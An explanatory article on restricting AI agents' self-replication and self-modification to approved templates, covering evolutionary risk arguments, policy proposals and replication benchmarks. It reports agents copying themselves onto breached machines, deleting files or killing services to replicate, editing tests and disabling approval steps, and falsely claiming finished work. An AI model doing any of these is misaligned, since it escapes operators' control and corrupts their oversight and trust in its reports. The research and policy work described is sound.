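# Restricting the copying and self-modification of AI agents to approved templates

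## What it means for an AI agent to copy or change itself

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, tools and permissions that let it act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Because an agent is stored as data on a computer, one that can access its own files or use a service that starts agents may be able to create more agents or change itself. Some researchers propose allowing an agent to copy itself, launch other agents or change itself only within a design that someone has already tested and approved. No complete scheme of this kind appears to be in use, though several parts of one exist in ordinary products.

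"Copy" and "change" each refer to several different events, and a rule written for one may not cover another. Telling these events apart requires knowing what an agent consists of.

### The parts of a coding agent

A coding agent that works on a company's software is built around a language model, which is made up of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. On its own, the model only answers text with more text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out that nothing carries over between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt.

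That caller is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness assembles a text for the model, carries out the action specified in the model's answer (such as opening a file), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It also enforces limits. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and distinguishes the sandbox, which fixes what the agent's process can reach, from the permission model, which fixes what the agent may do there without asking. Even a sound sandbox does not stop an agent from deleting the files it is there to improve.

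Gertler and his co-authors count instructions, tools and memory as parts of the harness too. This section lists them separately because they change at different speeds. Instructions are standing texts, such as an order to run the tests before finishing. The model reads them, but nothing in the text forces it to comply. Tools are the actions available to the agent, from searching to running commands. Credentials are the passwords and keys the agent uses to enter other services on somebody's behalf. They often sit in an ordinary file on the machine. *MalTool* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' tools, reports that any tool the agent runs can access them there. Memory is whatever the agent stores for later sessions.

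Each running agent is an instance, and many instances can share the same weights. Sharing weights does not settle whether two instances are the same agent, because performance can also depend on the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 12% in one harness and 2% in another. That is about six tasks against one, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but other comparisons show the same pattern. Safety also varies with the harness. OpenAI reported that, in its own preliminary experiments on a single evaluation, its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could be more than a hundred times lower under a production harness and instructions than in its research set-up.

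The opposite extreme is to place an agent's identity wholly outside the weights. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada, which runs on an unmodified Claude model. Ada is defined by a written card of values and habits of speech, together with a memory of earlier sessions, and Ada's designers say the arrangement would work with any model. This notion of sameness is sensible for a user who wants a familiar companion, but it doesn't help someone who has tested one instance and wants to know whether the results hold for another, since a different model with the same card may behave quite differently.

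For that second purpose, two instances are the same agent when their weights, harness, instructions, tools and permissions match. Each instance should have its own credentials, so that the owner can revoke one instance's keys without affecting the others. Persistent memory is harder to classify because it differs between instances by design but also affects what the agent does.

### Four events that pass for copying

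The simplest case is an operator starting more instances of an agent. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the manual page for a service that hosts agents, describes an agent as a numbered version of a configuration that includes a model, instructions and tools. The customer uses it to start sessions, Anthropic's term for running instances. No agent has to take part in the decision. Both the operator and the company hosting the instances can stop all of them. Even in this case, blocking new copies and ending existing ones are separate actions. When a customer archives an agent on this service, no new session can use it, but existing sessions continue.

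In spawning, by contrast, the agent itself requests the new instance, through a service the operator provides. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent can hand a side task to a helper that works separately and returns a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a helper normally starts without the parent's conversation but inherits the parent's tools unless its definition specifies otherwise. A variant that Anthropic calls a fork also inherits the whole conversation, along with the parent's model and instructions, and comes closest to an agent copying itself in the everyday sense. An agent can also write a program that runs many other agents in the background, which Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* suggests for jobs such as a change across 500 files.

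Spawned helpers can still be stopped by the operator, who controls the harness that launched them, and by the model's provider. In Claude Code, the main agent can send a message to wake a helper that it stopped itself, but not one that the user stopped. The permissions a helper receives deserve more attention. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) hold that a spawned agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions. Not all products work that way. On Anthropic's hosted service, all agents in a session share the same files and credentials, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*.

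An agent may also copy its harness to another machine while still using the same rented model. Because a harness is ordinary software, the agent could install it there, along with its instructions and memory, and connect it to the provider's model with an account key. The operator may then have no control over the machine. The provider can still stop the copy by refusing its calls to the model, since every step of the loop needs a new call. But the provider must first distinguish those calls from the calls of legitimate customers, which is hard if the copy uses a stolen key or has its own account. An arrangement like Ada's could also switch to another provider's model.

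The last event is the transfer of the weights themselves, along with the harness, to computers outside the operator's control. The copy then no longer needs a model provider to run, so only the computers' owner, a hosting company, or an authority that can compel either of them can stop it. Withdrawing the agent's credentials would shut it out of other services but leave it running. If the model is proprietary, the agent would first have to steal the weights, but if the developer has published them, it would only have to download a copy and find enough hardware.

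Researchers do not always distinguish between these events. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying its weights, code and runtime software onto other machines without human supervision. Taken strictly, this definition excludes an agent that copies only its harness and runs it with a rented model. The paper's experiment, however, counts a model as having replicated once it launches one more instance of its service inside the cluster of machines where it already runs, where the operator can still switch it off. A reported replication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event the testers counted.

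### From notes to new weights

Self-modification has a similar range. At the mild end, an agent keeps notes. Claude Code can give a helper a folder that persists between conversations, and the harness adds the start of the notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, to the helper's standing instructions. A note written in one conversation can therefore act as an instruction in a later one. Anthropic also offers "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises what the agents have stored. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the customer chooses whether the new memory takes effect automatically or only after review. Notes are readable text that an operator can inspect and delete.

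An agent may also edit its own instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its core instructions in a file named SOUL, which it can rewrite. Liu and colleagues placed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and found that weaker models mostly read the posts without editing the file, while more advanced ones tended to edit it. Strict security instructions at the start made edits much rarer. The agents also stored what they had learned in other places, including log files, skill files and Python code, so an operator who watches only the instruction file will miss these changes.

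These edits did no measurable harm. The researchers gave four models a SOUL file that one of the models had rewritten, then tried 30 attacks that hid or disguised instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell for all four models, from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B, but for two of them the drop was only a single attack. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the forum, where posts about security were unusually common. The agents might well have learned something else from a forum focused on other topics.

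Changes to an agent's tools, permissions and harness code also affect the controls on the agent. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool the power to write files, and finally disables the approval step that governed the tool. They call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation", and no single edit in it need look alarming. The operator can restore an earlier version if one exists and the agent has not tampered with the restore mechanism. An agent can also alter its helpers instead of itself. Claude Code picks up an edited helper definition within seconds and uses it for the next launch, so an agent with permission to write to the folder that holds these definitions can redesign its helpers in the middle of a job.

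The most extensive kind of self-modification is retraining. *SIA* (2026) presents a self-improving system that updates both its harness and its weights, starting from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Training produces a new set of weights, so it is more accurate to say that the agent has changed its successor than itself. If the model is rented, the provider decides whether customers may train it. Anyone who kept the old weights can go back to them, but nobody can yet read a change in the weights the way they would read an edited note, so the only practical check is to test the new model.

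### When copying becomes evolution

Copying and changing are discussed together because, in combination, they can lead to evolution by natural selection. Biologists commonly name three conditions for a population to evolve this way: its members replicate, they vary and their copies inherit the variation, and the variation affects how many copies each member leaves (selection).

Natural selection does not require genes. An agent that copied only its weights would leave identical descendants, because weights copy exactly. But instructions, memory and harness code change, and a copy that includes them inherits whatever its parent has written there. Selection can also happen without a contest between agents. It happens when users keep the more flattering variant running, or when a clean-up program misses a variant that restarts itself.

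A small difference in copying rates is enough to make one variant of an agent far more common than another, even if nobody intends it. Suppose two variants start in equal numbers, and in each round every member of the first is replaced by an average of 1 copy and every member of the second by an average of 1.1. After 50 rounds, the second variant outnumbers the first by 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1.

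The process requires all of these conditions. Identical copies can multiply without limit, but the lineage never changes. An agent that rewrites itself but leaves no copies changes only itself. Variants that all leave equally many copies may drift, but in no particular direction. A company that starts a thousand sessions from one fixed configuration is therefore not making agents evolve, although it comes closer if the sessions write to a memory that later sessions read. Reid and colleagues list "adaptation pressures" among their risk factors. By this they mean that repeated interactions favour strategies that extract more value or outcompete peers, whatever the people behind the agents intended. They present this as a condition that makes failures more likely, which is far from evidence that agents in use today are evolving.

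### Approved templates

An approved template is a tested and signed description of an agent that specifies which parts are fixed across all copies and which may differ. The certifier tests the template, signs it and can withdraw the approval. When an agent requests another instance, a mechanism outside the agent's control compares the proposed copy with the template and refuses it if a fixed part does not match. Changing a fixed part requires a new approval. A template for the coding agent might fix the weights, harness, instructions and tools, let each copy keep notes on its own task, and forbid it to pass those notes to further copies. This would reduce inherited variation but would not by itself limit the number of copies.

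Anthropic's numbered configurations are fairly close in form to approved templates, but they have no certifier. The customer writes the configuration and can start sessions from it without an outside test or signature. Anthropic also lets the customer replace the model, instructions or tools for a single session. This is convenient, but a template would have to forbid it for its fixed parts.

Rules on spawning are already common but crude. In Claude Code, the user can list the types of helper that a main agent may launch, but the product ignores such a list in a helper's own definition. Helpers can launch other helpers, down to a fixed depth of five levels. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the company's coding agent, Codex, defaults to six concurrent threads and a depth of one, and users can change both. In March 2026, Willison (2026), who writes about AI tools, described helpers as widely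 supported across coding agents. A total ban on agents launching other agents would therefore outlaw a standard feature of existing products, so the practical question is which kinds of copying to allow.

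## Why restrict copying to approved templates, and the case against

Researchers called for limits on self-copying machines before coding agents could launch helpers. Proposals from 2017, 2021, 2024 and 2026 differ considerably in what they would forbid, and none quite amounts to a rule limiting agents to approved templates. The 2026 proposal relies on an argument from evolutionary biology that has drawn a serious objection.

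### What each proposal would forbid

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The twenty-second of the 23 principles calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It does not ban such systems outright or specify the measures. Because it covers only systems designed to improve or copy themselves, it would arguably miss a general coding agent that turned out to be capable of copying itself.

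Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, were much more concrete, though about physical machines. In the systems they discuss, software creates a new robot's specification by altering one parent's specification or mixing those of two parents, and 3D printers and robot arms then build the robot. Eiben and colleagues would allow this only in one or a few reproduction centres, where people could count the robots, limit how many are made per day, test each new one before release and halt the process with a kill switch. They could also inspect a specification before building anything from it, and destroy the specification if it failed inspection.

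Such a centre would not be applying a template rule, because every robot has a new design and needs its own test. Under a template rule, a certifier tests a template once and then lets any number of matching copies run. The centre also works partly because robots need motors and batteries. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere, and worry more that robots might stop sharing their operating data and so escape monitoring. As a further safeguard, they suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient needed for reproduction. Software needs no factory, and its nearest equivalent to such an ingredient is access to a rented model, which an agent with its own weights can do without.

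The strictest wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the wording is "be able to", a developer would have to show that an agent cannot copy itself without approval, not just that it has never done so.

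The Beijing signatories did not specify what a person must examine before approving a copy, or whether one approval can cover many copies. If a person has to assist with each copy, a coding agent that copies itself for a side task crosses the red line, and so do several products already on sale. If a person can approve a tested design once for all its copies, the red line allows copying from approved templates.

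The virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published the fourth proposal in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, recommends measures that "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures". According to a news summary, The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, gating replication means that a person must approve any step by which a system deploys or hosts itself. Treating variants as genetic material means recording where they came from and reviewing them before they spread. These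 variants include adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the weights of several models.

Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to a template rule, because it controls what a copy inherits as well as whether copying happens. But it lacks a signed description to compare a copy against. Rana and Singh (2026) supply that part in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper. They list "signed and revocable agent variants" among their conditions for releasing an agent, but do not explain what the signature should cover.

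### The evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made an earlier form of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts as selfish any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors would count as selfish, even if it did not aim to benefit itself.

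Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more specific about the conditions. Written out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. People copy AI agents, and agents are becoming able to copy themselves.
2. The copies differ from one another and pass their differences on.
3. Some of these differences affect how many further copies an agent leaves, and no human chooses which variants win.
4. Under these conditions, whatever spreads best becomes common, including traits that harm people.
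5. People should therefore keep control of copying, and of what copies inherit, before all these conditions hold at once.

Nobody in the debate disputes the first half of premise 1, but the second half is less settled. The Brighter Side reported that in April the PNAS paper still held that no known agent could fully replicate itself, but by July the researchers were citing experiments in which models had copied themselves.

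Premise 2 holds for agents that pass on their instructions or memory, and Müller and his co-authors add a reason to expect rapid change. Living things mostly depend on random mutation, but an AI system can write what it has learned into the version it passes on, or borrow useful public code. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes in its model that a single round of self-improvement can produce a very different program. Variation is also easier to prevent in AI systems than in biology. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that reproduced with heritable mutations over several generations, and notes that a model, unlike any organism, can set its mutation rate to zero, after which its lineage copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. The strongest scientific reason for preferring a template to a cap on numbers is that a template's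 fixed parts remove some of the variation that selection needs.

The versions differ on premise 3. Hendrycks thinks ordinary competition is enough. In a scenario he calls hypothetical, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the weaker instruction have more options and so tend to do better, and rivals copy the successful designs whether or not any manager wants agents that cheat.

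*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows mathematically that selection can push a population past a safety limit even when no individual agent changes. Suppose again that two variants start in equal numbers, and that one leaves 1 copy per round and the other 1.1. In the slower variant, 0.1% of agents try to launch copies without permission, and in the faster variant 1% do. The average across the population rises from 0.55% at the start to about 0.99% after 50 rounds, because nearly all the agents then belong to the faster variant. If a certifier had approved the starting population under a ceiling of 0.6%, the approval would no longer hold, even though every agent still behaves as it did in the tests.

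For premise 4, the best evidence comes from experiments with digital organisms. More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a closed software world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray did not specify what counted as success. Parasites evolved that left out the copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve in software without anybody designing it. But the programs exploited one another, in a world with no people and little else to compete for, so it remains an inference that such programs would harm humans. Müller and his co-authors base that inference on shared resources. According to a release from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms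 may soon emerge*), they think an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. It is very uncertain how fast such a system could grow and who would notice.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Much of the risk therefore depends on who decides which variants reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two situations. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and a variant spreads because it survives, acquires resources or evades restrictions, whether or not people want it to. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. Programs that improve prompts by generating variants and keeping the best ones fit the breeder scenario. Tierra was an ecosystem, although Ray kept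 it inside a sandbox.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the new version on benchmarks. Müller and his co-authors see techniques like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that humans chose the benchmarks and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. He seems right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which, as described, is a heavily automated breeding programme.

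In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people determine how well each program reproduces but cannot control which descendants it designs. They decide whether to keep a descendant only after the program has proposed it. A template rule would add control over the proposals, because it would rule out any descendant whose fixed parts had changed without a new approval.

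Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding will remain safe. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which have no bearing on whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals because of their superior cognitive ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That example supports his claim that skill does not automatically bring a drive to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only output moves. An agent with a command line and passwords has many more ways to cause trouble, and greater skill would make some of them harder to stop.

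### The domestication objection

Boudry's main objection is that AI systems are domesticated. He developed it with the philosopher Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), and PNAS published a short version in July 2026. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that natural selection comes in degrees, and that the more that intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process from above, the less Darwinian it becomes. Companies, regulators and customers all press AI systems to be obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery. Selfishness would have to come from direct programming or a very long period of blind selection, which AI systems have not gone through.

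Müller, Steels and Szathmáry anticipated some of this. They wrote that where developers publish their models' weights, copying and modifying the models takes few resources, and many different users influence which versions survive. A company may select for docility, while a downstream platform selects for engagement and an attacker for offensive skill. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Farmers and dog owners produced crops and dog breeds in the same decentralised way, often without thinking about it, and their varied tastes made the lineages diverge. When an attacker breeds an aggressive agent, the harm comes from the attacker's intentions.

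This is a fair answer to the claim that evolution is already out of human hands. It is less helpful to someone designing a limit on copying, because an agent bred to evade filters is a problem whatever philosophers call the process that produced it. The distinction can also fail inside a single company. If users keep the agents they find pleasant, Boudry can reasonably call that domestication. But the term doesn't fit when a clean-up program misses the agents that can restart themselves, because the company hasn't controlled the selection even though it owns all the machines involved.

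In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that such judgements can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the developer then runs 1,000 copies on 1,000 tasks each, the expected number of disasters is 100.

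Boudry answers in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about the underlying genetics. He grants that doing the same with AI carries some risk. But a dangerous dog was only one animal, and its owner had time to notice the problem before it had many descendants, whereas a flaw in an agent's weights is present in every copy from the first day.

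The point about rare failures also counts against approved templates. Certifiers judge by behaviour too, and if they miss a one-in-10,000 failure, every copy that matches the template is approved with the same flaw. Rare failures are therefore a stronger argument for limiting the number of copies and having a reliable way to stop them than for testing a design once and trusting the result.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues hold that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing, and that a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He adds that companies retrain models that seem deceptive, so deception makes a model less likely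 to propagate. But companies can retrain only against deception they detect, and a developer would release a model that behaved well only during tests. How often this happens is an empirical question that neither side's analogies with animals can settle.

The two sides also disagree about urgency, and each rejects the other's comparisons. Müller and colleagues had asked in PNAS whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a vast history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had missed their point, which was that people knew how such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes in advance, and he expects the same difficulty with AI. It is also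 unclear whether AI would need as many generations as a virus, because Boudry's estimates of thousands to millions of generations fit small random changes better than changes that a capable model designs.

### What the objection leaves standing

Boudry's case for calm rests on the fact that humans control which AI systems reproduce. He accepts that this is a reason to protect that control. He supports the PNAS paper's measures against self-replicating AI and thinks a ban on such agents in the wild is probably right. He finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice, but denies that this is close or that it would mean the end of the world. He notes that computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a permanent victory for either.

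The objection does, however, weaken the case for restricting copying that stays entirely within an operator's control. If Hendrycks is right, intervening in the ordinary market for agents would be justified, because he thinks competition alone selects for bad traits. If Boudry is right about domestication, the priority is the edge of the operator's control, where an agent could begin to run without anyone able to stop it. A company could then let its agents launch helpers on its own machines and focus its checks on anything that leaves those machines.

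One argument in the PNAS paper also counts against its proposal. The paper warns that any imperfect control selects for the ability to get round it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In its release, the authors' institute accordingly demands human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". No security system meets that standard, so if imperfect control were always self-defeating, there would be little point in building one.

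The analogy does not hold for identical copies, because antibiotic resistance depends on bacteria already varying and the survivors passing on what saved them. If a check stops 99 of 100 identical unauthorised copies, the one that gets through was lucky, and its descendants will be no better at evasion. A template that prevents inherited changes therefore makes imperfect enforcement less dangerous. Some danger remains, because real templates will let some things vary, such as notes, and attackers can build agents that never had a template.

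The argument from precaution is weaker than it first appears. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution ignores the benefits lost to a ban, and he cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as cases where it did harm. He does allow for a special principle against catastrophe. But the Rio passage itself supports part of his objection, because it covers only cost-effective measures, and Müller and colleagues don't estimate what theirs would cost.

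### Thresholds, and the price of a ban

Rana and Singh, who work in medical research in India, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators cannot apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can replicate or create instances without human involvement;
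- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, from benchmark scores and market success to the ability to evade controls;
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services or robots.

An ordinary coding agent, with its helpers, stored notes and command line, already has most of these properties. A checklist that only records whether each property is present would flag a large share of the agents now in use. The assessment needs to measure how many instances an agent can create, which notes reach further copies, and how much the variants differ in the number of copies they leave. Rana and Singh do not provide these measures. Their conditions for release are mostly yes-or-no rules, such as no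 unsupervised self-deployment and no acquisition of cloud computing by the agent itself. Ulrich, in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, comes closer to a numerical measure with replication-rate thresholds modelled on the figure that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease.

They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records, covering everything from prompts and memory states to merges and deployment settings. An investigator could then trace a harmful trait to the version where it appeared. If a product's agents rewrite their notes in every session, the records would be enormous, so the developer would need to decide which changes count as a new variant.

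How much a restriction on copying slows work depends largely on its form. Suppose a company wants to make the same kind of change in 500 files, and each file takes an agent three minutes. One agent would need 25 hours, while fifty copies working in parallel would finish in half an hour. A total ban on copying would lose nearly all of that saving. If a person must approve every copy and spends one minute on each, the approvals take 50 minutes, longer than the work itself, and few people would still be reading carefully by the fiftieth. With an approved template, a certifier does the slow examination once, and software compares each of the 50 copies with the template in moments. Cadotte's example of useful self-copying is a coding agent that divides a large task in this way. The danger he describes begins when some copies launch others outside the authorised environment.

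Requiring approved templates does more harm where the benefit comes from variation. Eiben and colleagues value robot evolution because robots could adapt their designs on the spot in mines, in damaged nuclear plants or on other planets. Requiring a distant certifier to approve each new design would remove much of that advantage. Researchers who build self-improving coding agents would face the same problem outside a sandbox. Hendrycks's own reasoning also implies that a voluntary rule would put the most careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would wait for approval before changing their agents while their competitors would not.

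## Testing whether an agent can replicate itself

Since restricting copying has drawbacks, a developer needs to know whether a particular agent needs the restriction. That depends on the agent's capability (whether it can set up a working copy of itself when it tries) and its propensity (whether it tries without being asked). Most published experiments measure capability, with a researcher telling the agent to replicate. The percentages in news reports are therefore not evidence of what an agent would do on its own.

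A designer needs to know both whether an agent can replicate itself and whether it tries to. An agent that can replicate but never tries is still dangerous if someone orders it to. If an agent keeps trying and failing, it may be harmless, but only until its owner upgrades the model.

Testers also have to choose between testing the component skills and testing the whole sequence. To replicate, an agent must obtain a machine, get the weights and harness onto it, install the supporting software, start everything and check that the copy works. In a component test, the agent attempts one of these steps from a fresh start. In an end-to-end test, it attempts all of them in order. If an agent succeeds at each of the five steps 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). The real figure could be higher, because agents can notice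 mistakes and retry, or lower, because an early mistake may not cause trouble until several steps later. Component tests show where an agent gets stuck, but not how often it would complete the whole sequence.

### Testing the skills one at a time

AI companies and the evaluation group METR began by testing components of self-replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and describes tasks such as installing a small public model on a rented server. None of these tasks required an agent to copy itself. They were also difficult to score. When OpenAI's staff read the runs that had passed its main tasks, they found that the agents had left major parts undone, in several cases by installing an easier model than the one requested. OpenAI did not count these runs as passes.

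In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assembled a much broader set of tests. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, deploying copies onto computers and keeping them running for long periods. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud company, and in another it has to deploy a copy that can then deploy a further copy. AISI ran all the tasks in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could.

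The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when the testers counted only the hardest variants. The scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is about 52% for an agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts. This measure is sensible if failed attempts have no consequences for the agent, but it is a poor guide to reliability, and an agent that triggers an alarm when it fails may not get ten attempts.

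According to *RepliBench*, AISI's web account of the work, models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments and to get model weights past realistic defences. Models sometimes failed for reasons other than lack of skill. They claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on. A tester who counts all of these failures as inability will underestimate what the agent can do.

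Scores on AISI's measure of replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Copying the whole agent

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the companies' component tests were falsely reassuring. In December 2024, they published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an end-to-end test of two agents, one running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They chose models with published weights so that a copy would not depend on a provider. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance "on the local device" and then did not intervene. In ten trials each, the Qwen agent succeeded nine times and the Llama agent five, and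 neither ever refused.

In three failed trials, the Llama agent did not work out how to replicate. For instance, it did not realise that a live copy needs its own running model, or it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected a conflict between two programs and shut down its own model, which ended the attempt.

The paper's title claims more than this experiment can support. A person had ordered the agents to copy themselves, whereas the Beijing red line concerns copying without human approval. The agents also had permission to use the machine, and the weights were already on it. Switching off the machine would have stopped both the original and the copy. Pan and colleagues had earlier run the test on two networked computers, and a copy started on the second. They then moved to a single isolated computer for safety and ran the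 ten trials there.

The March 2025 study was larger and somewhat stricter. The 32 agents had to request a new container (a walled-off environment that behaves like a separate computer), transfer their weights and code into it, and start both. The researchers supplied the address and password for requesting the container, but deliberately left some necessary software off the agent's installation list. Agents with larger models had two hours, and the others had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success if the model and the harness were both running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting.

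Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, though some passages of the paper give the number as nine. The best agent succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and one using Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3. Success rates rose with the models' scores on a general benchmark (a correlation of about 0.69), so replication looks more like a by-product of being good at ordinary computer work than a specialized ability. Ten trials are too few to show that the other agents can't replicate themselves, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

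Pan and colleagues also made the target environment harsher by removing software, occupying the network ports that the copy needed or leaving too little disk space. The one agent they tested this way still copied itself, in some cases by shutting down other services or deleting existing files. An agent that is only trying to copy itself can evidently do a lot of damage in the process.

### Copying onto a machine it must break into

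In both Fudan studies, the agent already had access to the place where the copy would run. Air and her colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in the United States, tested agents without that access in May 2026. Their agents first had to break into a second machine, then install a working model and harness there. The researchers gave the order in a single prompt and named the target, but did not say how it was vulnerable.

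Agents using Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give customers the weights of Claude and GPT models, so agents using those models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. A run counted as a success when the installed model answered requests.

| Model | Weights installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate excluding refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
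| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
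| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The most widely cited result is Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, which excludes four refusals and measures how often the agent copied another developer's model, not itself. Excluding refusals is fair when the concern is a determined attacker, since Air and colleagues found that refusals depended on how they framed the request. The rate over all runs is more informative about someone who asks once and gives up if refused.

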